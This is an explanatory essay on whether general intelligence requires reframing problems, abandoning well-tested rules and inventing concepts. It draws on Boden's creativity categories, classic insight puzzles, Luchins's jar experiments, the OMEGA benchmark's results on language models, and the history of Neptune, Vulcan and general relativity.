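# Does general intelligence require reframing problems and inventing new concepts?

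## What is the claim, and which abilities does it concern?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could learn and carry out the whole range of cognitive tasks that humans can, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. People do most of these tasks within a framework that someone else built. An accountant works within the rules of accounting, and a chemist plans a synthesis using a theory of molecules she learned as a student. Occasionally a person changes the framework itself, as Einstein did with space and time. Some AI researchers hold that a system is not generally intelligent until it can do this too, which involves restating problems, giving up rules that had always worked, and inventing new concepts. They usually also claim that today's systems can't do this.

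The necessity claim is that general intelligence requires these abilities, and the deficiency claim is that current systems lack them. Either could be true without the other. If a language model founded a new branch of physics next month, the deficiency claim would be false, but the necessity claim could still be true. A system might also lack the abilities altogether and still count as generally intelligent if the right standard is an ordinary adult, since very few adults found a science. Whether the abilities are necessary depends largely on what the term "general intelligence" ought to mean, which no test score can settle. The deficiency claim is about particular systems and can go out of date within months.

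Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether the field had already passed AGI. Hassabis defined AGI as having every cognitive capability humans have, at the highest level anyone has reached. The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just solve one, or produce a theory like general relativity. He said today's systems are "nowhere near that". A few weeks later, Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reported that he tied the arrival of AGI to "true creativity", which for him includes formulating the right questions. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, reported that by June he was describing true creativity as forming a genuinely new concept, with the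 rediscovery of relativity as a possible test. Producing a theory, formulating a question and forming a concept are different abilities, and a system might have one without the others.

The deficiency claim also varies in strength. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, and that large models of the present kind will be a key component of it. His colleague Tom Zahavy goes further in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), calling a modern language model "structurally incapable" of the leap from experience to new axioms. A single good counterexample would refute that claim, while the weaker claim that present models haven't yet made the leap could hold until the next release. Other versions are closer to an expert's hunch. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a commentary from November 2026, a mathematician with 45 years' experience discusses compressed sensing,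 the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build its image from far fewer scans. He believes that current models could not have formulated the questions that led to it, though they might have sped up the work with humans involved. He may well be right, but he doesn't report testing this.

### A journey across town

A car journey can illustrate four terms that recur in this debate. Suppose someone has to drive across an unfamiliar town with either a list of turns (left at the church, over the bridge, second right) or a map. Each is a *representation*, a way of encoding the problem that determines which objects, properties and moves are recorded. The list contains a few landmarks and turns in order, while the map contains the streets and their relative positions.

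Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, built models of problem solving to compare these two formats. Text is sequential, like the list, whereas a diagram organizes information by location in a plane. A bare list of turns contains less information than the map, but a long document describing every junction could in principle let the driver redraw the whole map. It would still be a worse tool, because she would have to work through dozens of sentences to discover that two streets run side by side, which she can simply see on the map. Larkin and Simon call such a pair informationally equivalent. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences* (2024), a study of Simon's idea, compares the pair to the same data encoded in a computer in two ways, each suited to different processing. So a change of representation can make a hard problem easy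 without adding any facts.

The representation also determines the *problem space*, which is the set of states, permitted moves and goal that a solver searches. The idea comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. As Anderson (1993) explains their account, a move (an "operator") consists of a condition that must hold before it applies and a change it makes to the state. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the player shifts a stack of disks between three pegs, a disk may move only if it is on top of its peg and smaller than every disk on the destination peg. With three disks there are 27 possible arrangements, and solving the puzzle means finding a path through them. For the driver with the map, the states are junctions, and a move takes her along a street to the next one. For the driver with the list, the states are lines of the list, and the only move is to carry out the next line. If the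 bridge is shut, she has no move left, even if other routes exist.

The corresponding idea for explanations is a *hypothesis space*, the set of explanations that a learner can currently state and compare. Say the driver expects a church and finds a canal. With the list, she can suppose that she misread a line or that the list is wrong. With the map, she can also suppose that she is one street too far east, and check. But neither the list nor the map includes time. If the same trip takes ten minutes on Sunday and forty on Monday, a driver who can describe the world only in streets and turns cannot state or test the right explanation. She lacks a *concept*, a general idea that groups cases together and that she can reuse in new statements. Once she has the concept of rush hour, she can say that the bridge is slow at rush hour, predict tomorrow's delay, and leave earlier.

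### Three abilities that can come apart

*Reframing* means representing a problem differently, so that its states, moves or goal change. The driver reframes when she throws away the list and buys a map. She also reframes if she notices that she needs to be in the meeting at nine but not in the building, and calls in. Both solutions use existing concepts, so a solver can reframe without inventing new ones.

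*Giving up a generalisation* means no longer relying on a rule that fitted past cases, and looking for a replacement. Suppose the bridge has been the fastest way north for two years, and then for a fortnight it isn't. The driver may drop the rule before she has a better one, and spend the next month trying side roads. During that month she has given up a generalisation but has not yet formed a new concept.

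*Concept invention* means introducing a new term or representation that makes new statements, predictions or proofs practical. The word "practical" is needed because the driver could, in principle, do without "rush hour" and keep a table of every street and the times it was slow, but she couldn't plan much with the table. She can also coin the term without abandoning any rule she had relied on.

Real episodes in science combine these abilities, which is partly why people confuse them. They are fairly easy to separate in Friedrich von Kekulé's discovery of the structure of benzene, which the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) describes in *Computer Models of Creativity*. The assumption that organic molecules are basically strings of carbon atoms ruled out a ring. Kekulé dropped that assumption, which changed the set of structures a chemist could consider. But the closed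 ring he proposed instead was already a familiar idea. An examiner could therefore learn something about dropping a rule and reframing from a test based on the benzene story, but rather little about concept invention.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Much of this debate uses terms that Boden developed long before language models existed. She defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both new and valuable, and distinguishes three kinds. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting. *Transformational* creativity changes or drops one of the rules that define a style, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Her scientific example is Kekulé's benzene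 ring. Her artistic example, from an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, is cubism. Classical portraiture allowed only one viewpoint, so a face in profile had one eye. The cubists abandoned that convention, which allowed Picasso to paint two eyes on the same side of a woman's face.

In the terms used above, exploration searches a problem space and transformation replaces it. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns Boden's scheme into procedures for language models. Its transformational procedure may change the rules or assumptions that determine which solutions are admissible, but not the task's fixed requirements. The driver may drop the assumption that she has to go by car, but she would fail at the task if she dropped the requirement to be at the meeting by nine.

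People who make the deficiency claim mostly have transformation in mind. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) puts relativity and non-Euclidean geometry in that class. It counts move 37, the famous surprise move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as exploration because the move broke no rule of Go. That seems right if the relevant space is defined by the rules of Go, but it is less clear if the space is the body of strategy that professional players had built up, because the move went against that strategy. Boden warns that the border between exploration and transformation is not sharp. Any change of rule, however small, permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is fundamental or a tweak. Two people can therefore agree on what a model did and still disagree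 about whether it was exploration or transformation.

Boden's ranking of the three by difficulty is the reverse of what most people now assume. Writing in 2009, she thought combination was the hardest for a computer, because a machine could generate endless new pairings but lacked the rich world knowledge needed to pick out the interesting ones. She thought transformation itself was less difficult, since evolutionary programs already made random changes to their own rules, and engineers used them to design engines. But these programs often had no way to tell a good change from a useless one, so in many cases a human did the selecting. Language models have since acquired a very large store of world knowledge, but her point about selection still stands. It affects how to read the deficiency claim: since programs can easily break rules, the ability at issue is choosing the right rule to break.

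### New to whom?

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers train it in two main stages. In pre-training, an algorithm works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log *p*(next word | preceding words). The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scorer grades them, and training raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. The scorer can be a program that checks a calculation, for example, or a second model that imitates human preferences. After that the parameters normally stay fixed. Models, as Hassabis put it in the Observer report, are "kind of frozen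 and put out into the world", so a concept that turns up in one conversation does not change the model unless somebody saves it and trains the model on it.

The first stage makes it hard to test for invention. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them, which she calls P-creative (for psychological), from ideas that are also new in history, or H-creative. A girl who works out for herself that she can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them off has had a P-creative idea, although mathematicians have known the trick for centuries. Her teacher can tell because he knows what the class has covered. Hardly anyone knows a language model's training text that well. It includes a large part of everything people have published, and an argument that looks fresh to the examiner may come from a little-read thesis. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles,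 saw the general problem before today's chatbots existed. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that unlimited training data lets experimenters give a system as much skill as they like, and that this skill then masks how well the system copes with anything unfamiliar. Like Boden, he distinguishes two kinds of novelty. Some situations are new only to the system, while others are also new to its developers, who might otherwise have built in the answer without meaning to.

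There are a few ways to avoid this problem. Chollet's is to write new tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. Another is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date and ask it for something that people discovered later. A third is to require ideas that are new in history, which must also be new to the system. Success on this third test gives the strongest positive evidence, but failure shows much less, because nearly all humans would fail too. Boden cites the AI pioneer Seymour Papert's warning against the "superhuman human fallacy", which is to declare that AI has failed whenever it falls short of the greatest human minds.

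Historical novelty also takes time to judge. In November 2026, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI still had no genuine creativity, because no AI had independently posed a question on a par with the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician working with the model Claude had claimed a proof of that hypothesis, about 250,000 pages long and not yet checked by human mathematicians. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) accuses the colleague of moving the goalposts. His better objection is that mathematicians take years to give that much prestige to an open problem, and the best models have been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than a year, so nobody could know yet if a model had posed a question of that rank.

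## What happens when a problem is reframed, and can models do it?

The nine-dot puzzle is the usual illustration of "thinking outside the box". Nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the solver has to connect all of them with four straight lines without lifting the pen or retracing a line. One solution starts at the top-left dot and follows the top row to a point one space beyond the last dot. The second line runs diagonally down and to the left through two dots, ending one space below the bottom-left dot. The third goes straight up the left-hand column to the starting dot, and the fourth runs diagonally through the centre dot to the bottom-right one.

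Very few people find this solution, typically under 5% after ten minutes, according to Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022) in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution*. The popular explanation, from the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people organise what they see into wholes, is that people see a square and don't consider lines that leave it. If that were the main difficulty, telling people that they may leave the square should make the puzzle easy. Burnham and Davis (1969) tried this in *The nine-dot problem* and found the instruction "marginally effective". Adding two dots outside the square helped far more. In similar tests by Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba in 1981, many participants drew lines outside the square and still failed. According to Kershaw and Ohlsson in *Training for Insight*, the instruction worked only when combined with hints that gave away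 part of the solution, such as the first line.

Telling people they may draw outside the square gives them many more lines to consider but doesn't help them choose between them. Kershaw and Ohlsson think the real obstacle is that people don't like to change direction where there is no dot, even though they are willing to draw past the last dot. In 2001 they gave 30 students a set of practice puzzles, some of which required such turns. Of these students, 63% then solved a variant of the nine-dot puzzle, compared with 37% of 30 students who had no practice and 27% of 30 whose practice puzzles had turns only on dots. In the first group, 17 of the 19 students who completed the practice solved the variant, compared with two of the other 11. Those 19 may have been better at puzzles to begin with, so this difference is weaker evidence that the practice helped than the difference between the trained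 and untrained groups.

In an earlier experiment that Ormerod and colleagues describe, 16 of 40 people who had solved the puzzle before failed to solve it again in two 30-second attempts. Thirteen of the 16 drew lines outside the dots, so they apparently remembered the famous insight but couldn't use it.

### The chessboard with two corners missing

In other puzzles, finding the new representation nearly solves the problem. A chessboard has 64 squares, and removing two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62. A domino covers two adjacent squares, so 31 dominoes have exactly the right area. The puzzle is whether they can cover the board.

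Most people start by imagining dominoes on the board. In this representation, a state is a partial layout, a move adds a domino, and the goal is a full cover. The solver gets stuck with a couple of gaps, removes some dominoes, and tries again. No layout works, but she can prove that only by ruling out every one, and an intact board has nearly 13 million complete layouts.

The colours give a much shorter argument. Adjacent squares differ in colour, so every domino covers one black square and one white, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the sawn board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no layout can succeed. The solver has replaced the layout with a pair of numbers, the count of uncovered squares of each colour. The pair starts at (32, 30), and each domino subtracts (1, 1). After 30 dominoes, all of the millions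 of layouts reach the same state, (2, 0), where the two remaining squares have the same colour and no domino can cover them.

Colour plays no part in the rules, so the puzzle would be the same on a plain grid, where the solver would have to think of colouring the squares herself. Other representations also work. Shmuel Winograd, a computer scientist, counted the dominoes that cross from each row into the next. The top row has seven squares, and dominoes lying flat in it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stand upright and extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, and the same reasoning applies all the way down. Each of the seven borders between rows is crossed by an odd number of upright dominoes, so the total number of upright dominoes is odd. Turning the board sideways shows that the number of flat dominoes is odd too.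 The total number of dominoes must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31, so it can't be done.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy proposed this puzzle in 1964 as a hard test for theorem-proving programs. When resolution, a standard method of automated proof, works from McCarthy's logical formulation, the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. An algorithm that treats squares as points and tries to pair each one with a neighbour can settle the question quickly without using colour, but somebody first had to see that the tiling problem is also a pairing problem.

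In their paper *In Search of Insight* (1990), Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied how people come to see this argument. They gave people boards that drew more or less attention to the two kinds of square. One board was blank, for example, and another had "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. People with the bread-and-butter board found the argument sooner than people with the blank one. Kaplan and Simon concluded that successful solvers look for what stays the same from one failed attempt to the next. In this problem, the two squares left over after each failed attempt always have the same colour, and a solver who notices this has the main part of the proof.

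### Restating a river crossing

In an old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank or in the boat, they eat the missionaries. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), Saul Amarel, a computer scientist at RCA Laboratories, reframed the puzzle five times, and each version was easier to solve than the one before.

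He began with a literal description, in which every person has a name and the moves are to board the boat, cross, and get out. He first proved that the rule about safety in the boat is redundant, because if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat must have been safe too. A solver can therefore stop checking the boat and treat a whole crossing as one move. He then dropped the names, because only the number of missionaries and cannibals on each bank matters. A state becomes three numbers: missionaries on the left bank, cannibals on the left bank, and 1 or 0 for whether the boat is there. The puzzle starts at (3, 3, 1) and should end at (0, 0, 0). In *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978), McCarthy counts 128 states with names, since each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank (2⁷), and 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 without them.

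Amarel's next version uses a symmetry. Reversing a valid solution and exchanging the banks gives another valid solution, so the solver needs to search only half the way. Finally, he drew the states on a grid, with missionaries on one axis and cannibals on the other. If there are missionaries on both banks, each bank is safe only if it has at least as many missionaries as cannibals. Since the totals are equal, the left bank must then have equal numbers of each. The only other safe cases have all the missionaries on one side. On the grid, the safe states form a letter Z, and solving the puzzle means moving along the top bar, down the diagonal and along the bottom. Amarel wrote general rules for getting from one stroke of the Z to the next, and with those a program needs practically no search, however large the party. He reports that people also found the puzzle much easier on the grid.

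Getting everyone across the river takes eleven crossings. The sixth is the hard one, when a missionary and a cannibal have to row back to the starting bank. Amarel notes that people tend to overlook this move because it looks like a step backwards, even though it is the only useful one available then.

He also considered which of these steps a machine could take. Proving a rule redundant, checking a symmetry and exploiting it all seemed feasible with the methods of the time, but he wrote that there was "very little knowledge" about choosing the basic elements and the form of the representation. McCarthy returned to this difficulty in his notes ten years later, asking how a program could get from the English statement of the puzzle to the useful representation. He warned that a programmer who translates the puzzle into logic can easily slip in an idea of how to solve it, so that the program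 is credited with reframing the human did.

### Two theories of getting stuck

Psychologists have two main explanations of why people get stuck on puzzles like these and how they recover. In Stellan Ohlsson's theory of *representational change*, a problem reminds the solver of knowledge that seems relevant but isn't, and this knowledge adds constraints that the problem does not contain. The solver runs out of moves and can continue only after relaxing one of these constraints.

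Günther Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) tested the theory with false equations in Roman numerals, laid out in matchsticks. The solver has to make each equation true by moving one stick. VI = VII + I is fairly easy. Moving a stick from the seven to the six gives VII = VI + I, and only the numbers change, as people expect in arithmetic. In I = II + II, the stick has to come from the plus sign, which gives I = III − II. In III = III + III, the solver has to turn the upright stick of the plus sign to make a second equals sign. This gives III = III = III, which people don't usually think of as an equation. Solution rates fell in this order, as the theory predicts, because each puzzle requires the solver to relax a more basic assumption about arithmetic than the one before.

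The rival theory, *progress monitoring*, comes from James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle (2001). They assume that a solver picks the line that cancels the most dots, looks ahead a few lines at most, and checks whether she is on schedule. To be on schedule, a line must cancel at least as many dots as

dots remaining ÷ lines remaining.

The nine-dot puzzle allows four lines for nine dots, so the first line must cancel at least 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25, dots to stay on pace. A line along the top row cancels three. That leaves six dots for three lines, so the next line must cancel two. A line down the right-hand column does this, and a line along the bottom row cancels two more. The last line must then cancel the remaining two dots, but no straight line from the bottom-left corner passes through both. Because each of the first three lines cancelled enough dots, the solver had no reason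 to look for a different kind of line until only one was left.

This account predicts, surprisingly, that the nine-dot problem should be easier to solve with three lines than with the usual four. Three lines are enough if they are long and meet at very sharp angles. Each line must then cancel three dots, so the solver falls behind that rate straight after the first line and should start looking for other ideas sooner. Ormerod and colleagues tested the prediction on 136 adults, and 24 of 69 solved the three-line version, compared with nine of 67 who solved the usual one. If the difficulty were only a reluctance to turn in empty space or at a sharp angle, the three-line version should have been harder.

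*Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight*, however, set up a case in which progress monitoring and representational change make opposite predictions, tracked people's eye movements, and found that representational change predicted performance better. The theories also conflict less than they seem to, because progress monitoring mainly explains when people start looking for a new approach, while representational change explains which approaches they can't yet see. Amarel's sixth crossing seems to involve both, because the move looks bad by a crude measure of progress and people therefore don't consider it.

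### What guides the search for a new representation?

Reframing can be described as a search one level up from ordinary problem solving. The solver tries each possible representation for a while to see if it makes the problem easier. This is worthwhile if finding the new representation and solving the problem in it take less work than continuing with the old one. Reframing the chessboard problem saves an enormous amount of work. But there are unlimited ways to describe a chessboard, and nearly all are useless, so a solver that tried them at random would do worse than one that kept placing dominoes.

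Solvers need some way to narrow the search, and Ormerod and colleagues complain that neither theory explains where a stuck solver should look next. They propose that people are conservative and look in the nearest places first, starting with the wording of the problem, then their own failed attempts, and only then their memory and surroundings. For example, two failed attempts at the nine-dot problem may cancel the same number of dots but differ in the angle between their lines. Comparing them shows the solver that she can vary the angle. In the same way, she can discover that lines may differ in length, so a line can be longer than the row of dots.

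Their experiment gives this some support. Of the 69 people who tried the three-line puzzle first, 29 went on to solve the four-line one, compared with 9 of the 67 who started with the four-line puzzle. Trying the four-line puzzle first did not help people solve the three-line one. Ormerod and colleagues attribute the difference to what people discovered while attempting the three-line puzzle, since those attempts naturally involve long lines and sharp angles. But all participants also saw the correct solution to their first puzzle before starting the second, which may explain some of the benefit.

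Kaplan and Simon's solvers also learned from failure, by noticing what their failures had in common. Amarel relied more on analysis, looking for conditions that could be dropped, details that made no difference, and symmetries. A program can look for all of these. Counting, odd and even numbers, and black and white squares were familiar long before anyone applied them to these puzzles, so the solver has to find that one of them fits.

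### When practice gets in the way

Past success can also point the search in the wrong direction. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with problems about measuring water. The solver has to measure out a target amount using three jars, A, B and C, of known sizes. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, she can fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice. That leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100, so the rule is B − A − 2C. Luchins gave people several problems in a row that this rule solves, followed by problems of two other kinds.

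| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | B − A − 2C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

In the middle problem both rules work, and people who had practised the long rule mostly went on using it. They poured more water than they needed to, but they got the right answer. In the last problem the long rule gives 42, which is wrong, and only A − C works. People without the practice usually solve it easily by filling the first jar and pouring off enough to fill the third, but many of those who had practised the long rule got stuck. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

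Luchins's experiment includes a control that most tests of creativity lack. Unpractised people can solve the last problem, so when practised people fail it, the cause must be the practice rather than difficulty or missing knowledge. A language model has trained on far more problems than any of Luchins's participants practised on, and for famous puzzles its training data includes the answers. A model that gives the colour argument for the sawn chessboard may therefore be reframing the problem or just recalling the answer.

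One way to separate the two is to alter a familiar puzzle so that the known answer is wrong. McCarthy asked for something similar in 1978, when he wrote that a program should be able to solve modified versions of the river puzzle and defend its solution. In the chessboard puzzle, removing two corners from the same edge instead of opposite ones leaves 31 squares of each colour. Dominoes can then cover the board, with three in the shortened row and four in each of the others, so a model that still answers "impossible" is reciting. A harder version removes both neighbours of a corner square, plus two squares of the other colour somewhere else. This leaves 30 squares of each colour, so the famous colour argument does not rule out a covering, but no domino can cover the corner square because it has no neighbour left.

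Failure on such a puzzle is good evidence of fixation if the model solves the same problem in an unfamiliar form. Otherwise, it may only have misread the question. Success is harder to interpret. The altered version is often easier than the original, as with the two corners on one edge, and a model can solve it by plain reasoning without changing how it represents the problem. Lateral-thinking riddles do require reframing, because they depend on an assumption that the listener makes without noticing. But the well-known ones circulate with their answers, so only new riddles make a fair test.

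### OMEGA, a test built on Boden's categories

A program that generates problems can avoid the difficulty with famous puzzles. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 such programs to generate problems in algebra, geometry, combinatorics and other areas, at roughly the level of a demanding American school competition. It adapts Boden's three kinds of creativity into three tests, each with its own training and exam problems. In the *exploratory* test, the exam problems are harder versions of the training problems. In the *compositional* test, the model must combine two skills that it practised separately. In the *transformative* test, the exam problems resemble the training problems, but the practised method fails or becomes impractically long.

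One pair of problems is about counting words. In training, the model might have to count the five-letter words that it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. The natural method is to count the words with one c, two c's and three c's separately, then add the results. The exam problem asks for the number of words of length *n*, given *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Counting by cases would now take a long time. It is quicker to start with the 3ⁿ words that would be possible without the limit on copies, then subtract the three that use a single letter throughout, since the limit excludes only those. This gives 3ⁿ − 3.

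Another pair is about equations. The model practises on cubics solvable by trying fractions, and then meets x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which no fraction solves. Substituting x = t − 2/t cancels most of the terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which becomes a quadratic in t⁵ when multiplied by t⁵. (The paper calls it a quadratic in t², apparently by mistake.) One solution is t⁵ = 8, so x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196.

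Sun and colleagues ran all three tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each setting and measured its accuracy before and after. It improved a lot on harder problems of a familiar type, at least in some areas. On logic-grid puzzles, its accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points on problems like those in training and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The model improved less on problems that required combining two skills. It often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in most cases it gained no more than about six points on problems that needed both. Its largest gains, 7.5 and 15 points, came from pairs of closely related skills.

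The model's accuracy on the transformative problems was mostly below 20% before training and often zero afterwards. In one setting it gained ten points, but when Sun and colleagues read its working, they found it was still using the old method, which happened to work on a few of the easier variants. Grading only the answers would have made this look like a small success at reframing.

Before training, the model solved 70% of the transformative versions of problems on matrix rank, a standard quantity in linear algebra. Training raised its score on the ordinary versions by 56 points but cut its score on the transformative ones by 30 points. This is very close to Luchins's result. Lack of ability can't explain the drop, because the model had solved most of the transformative problems before it practised the ordinary ones.

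The scores near zero are harder to interpret, because the model couldn't solve those problems before training either. It may have failed to think of the shortcut, or it may have been too weak to use it. The nine-dot researchers separated these explanations by giving hints. A similar hint here would tell the model to count all the words and subtract the bad ones. If the model then got the right answer, the reframing was the step it had been missing.

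Sun and colleagues also tested four of the leading models of early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. These models faced only problems of increasing complexity, not the transformative test, so OMEGA's worst scores are not direct evidence about them. Their accuracy started out nearly perfect and fell towards zero as the problems grew. On the largest version of a problem about distributing letters among containers, even dozens of attempts produced no correct answer. Yet a program that treats equivalent situations as one has to consider only 36 of them. Amarel reduced the number of situations in the same way when he stopped naming the missionaries. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some apparent trouble with long calculations is really a failure to find a compact representation.

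DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning also shows that being ready to change course isn't enough. In about 38% of its wrong answers to the easiest problems, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. In other cases it switched from one wrong approach to another. On matrix rank, the share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% on the easiest problems to under 40% on the hardest, while the share spent guessing the answer grew. The model often dropped a good approach, which is the opposite of what people do when they stay stuck on the nine dots. Both have trouble with progress monitoring, or reliably telling whether the current approach is working. Sun and colleagues suggest building this ability with a controller that detects when the usual strategy has stalled and then looks for a different family of solutions.

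The newest model in the study dates from April 2025, and frontier systems have improved greatly since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. A stronger model might pass the transformative test without inventing a new concept. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard textbook trick, and algebraists have long known the substitution t − 2/t, so the model could have learned both methods in training and recognised where they apply. That would still be real reframing, and it is much of what a good mathematician does.

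## When should a well-tested rule be given up, and do models give it up?

In Luchins's jar problems, a solver can see at once that her practised rule has failed, because it gives 42 units when the target is 25. An astronomer whose prediction fails has more trouble finding the fault, because she derived the prediction from a law of gravity, a list of known planets, estimates of their masses and some assumptions about her instruments, and any of these could be wrong. In the nineteenth century, two planets departed from their predicted paths. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed the same repair in both cases, and it worked in only one of them.

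### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus was clearly off the course that Newton's law of gravity predicted. Some astronomers wondered whether the law failed so far from the Sun. Le Verrier kept the law and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He used the deviations in Uranus's course to calculate the planet's position, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position on his first night of searching.

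The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was much smaller. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun shifts each century. The pull of the other planets accounts for a shift of about 532 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the true shift was 38 arcseconds larger than the known planets could explain, and Simon Newcomb later raised the excess to 43. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor claimed to have watched a dark disc cross the Sun, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. They searched for it during eclipses for decades, but nobody could repeat the few sightings announced. Photographs taken early in the twentieth century ruled out any body large enough to explain the excess.

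Another American astronomer, Asaph Hall, tried changing the law instead. Newton's force weakens with the square of the distance, and in 1894 Hall suggested the exponent might be 2.00000016 rather than 2. If the exponent is 2 + δ, a nearly circular orbit turns by about πδ extra radians per lap. Mercury completes about 415 laps a century, so Hall's δ of 0.00000016 adds up to 43 arcseconds. But the same exponent would turn the Moon's orbit by an extra 140 arcseconds or slightly less a century, and Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out by 1903.

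The explanation that lasted came from Einstein's general theory of relativity in 1915, which replaces the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. It gives an extra turn per lap of

6πGM ÷ [c²a(1 − e²)],

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the orbit and *e* a measure of how stretched it is. Over a century this comes to 43 arcseconds. Hall had picked his exponent to get that answer, whereas astronomers already knew every number in Einstein's formula.

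### Which assumption is at fault?

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, explained the logic of such cases in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Call the law under test *T* and the other assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. The prediction follows only from all of them together, so if it fails, the most that logic allows is

not (*T* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ).

When a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it, including the law used to make it, is false, but the failure doesn't show which. Uranus departed from its predicted orbit because astronomers had wrongly assumed that they knew all the planets, while Mercury did so because Newton's law of gravity was wrong. Duhem thought that no rule could settle which assumption to give up, and that physicists had to rely on what he called good sense.

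Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a *paradigm*, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. They usually treat a failed prediction, or *anomaly*, as one more puzzle, and often set it aside for decades. If important anomalies resist every attempt to solve them, a field may enter a *crisis*, in which people lose confidence in the paradigm and propose many rival versions of it. Kuhn thought that scientists reject a paradigm only when they have another to replace it.

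This caution is reasonable, because every theory faces some anomalies at any given time. If physicists had dropped Newton's law because of Uranus, they would have lost an excellent law and missed Neptune. But if they always patch a law, they can never find out that it is wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later proposed judging a repair by whether it also predicts something new and the prediction comes true. Le Verrier's repair of Uranus's orbit predicted where Galle would find Neptune. His repair of Mercury's orbit also made a prediction that astronomers could check with a telescope, and it deserved to be taken seriously until they had checked. Its defenders later proposed swarms of bodies too small to see, which explained the 43 arcseconds but predicted very little else.

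### Einstein had no crisis to respond to

Kuhn denied that the Mercury anomaly led physicists through his sequence from anomaly to crisis to a new theory, writing that it had played no part in creating the crisis. Zahavy describes Newton's law in that period as extremely accurate, with Mercury the only known exception.

Einstein started from a conflict between special relativity, which he published in 1905, and Newton's law of gravity. Special relativity assumes that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and that they all measure the same speed of light. It follows that people moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. But in Newton's law, the force between two bodies depends on the distance between them at a single moment. If people disagree about which events share that moment, the law can't be right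 as it stands, however well it fits the data.

In 1907, Einstein realized that someone falling freely does not feel her own weight. Similarly, someone in a closed room could not tell whether the room was standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space. This idea became the *equivalence principle*. It depends on a fact physicists already knew, that the mass that resists a push always equals the mass that gravity acts on. Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, according to Zahavy. Newton's theory is consistent with the equality but treats it as a coincidence. So one of the clues that led Einstein away from Newton's theory was a rule that had never failed, which a search for anomalies in the data would have missed.

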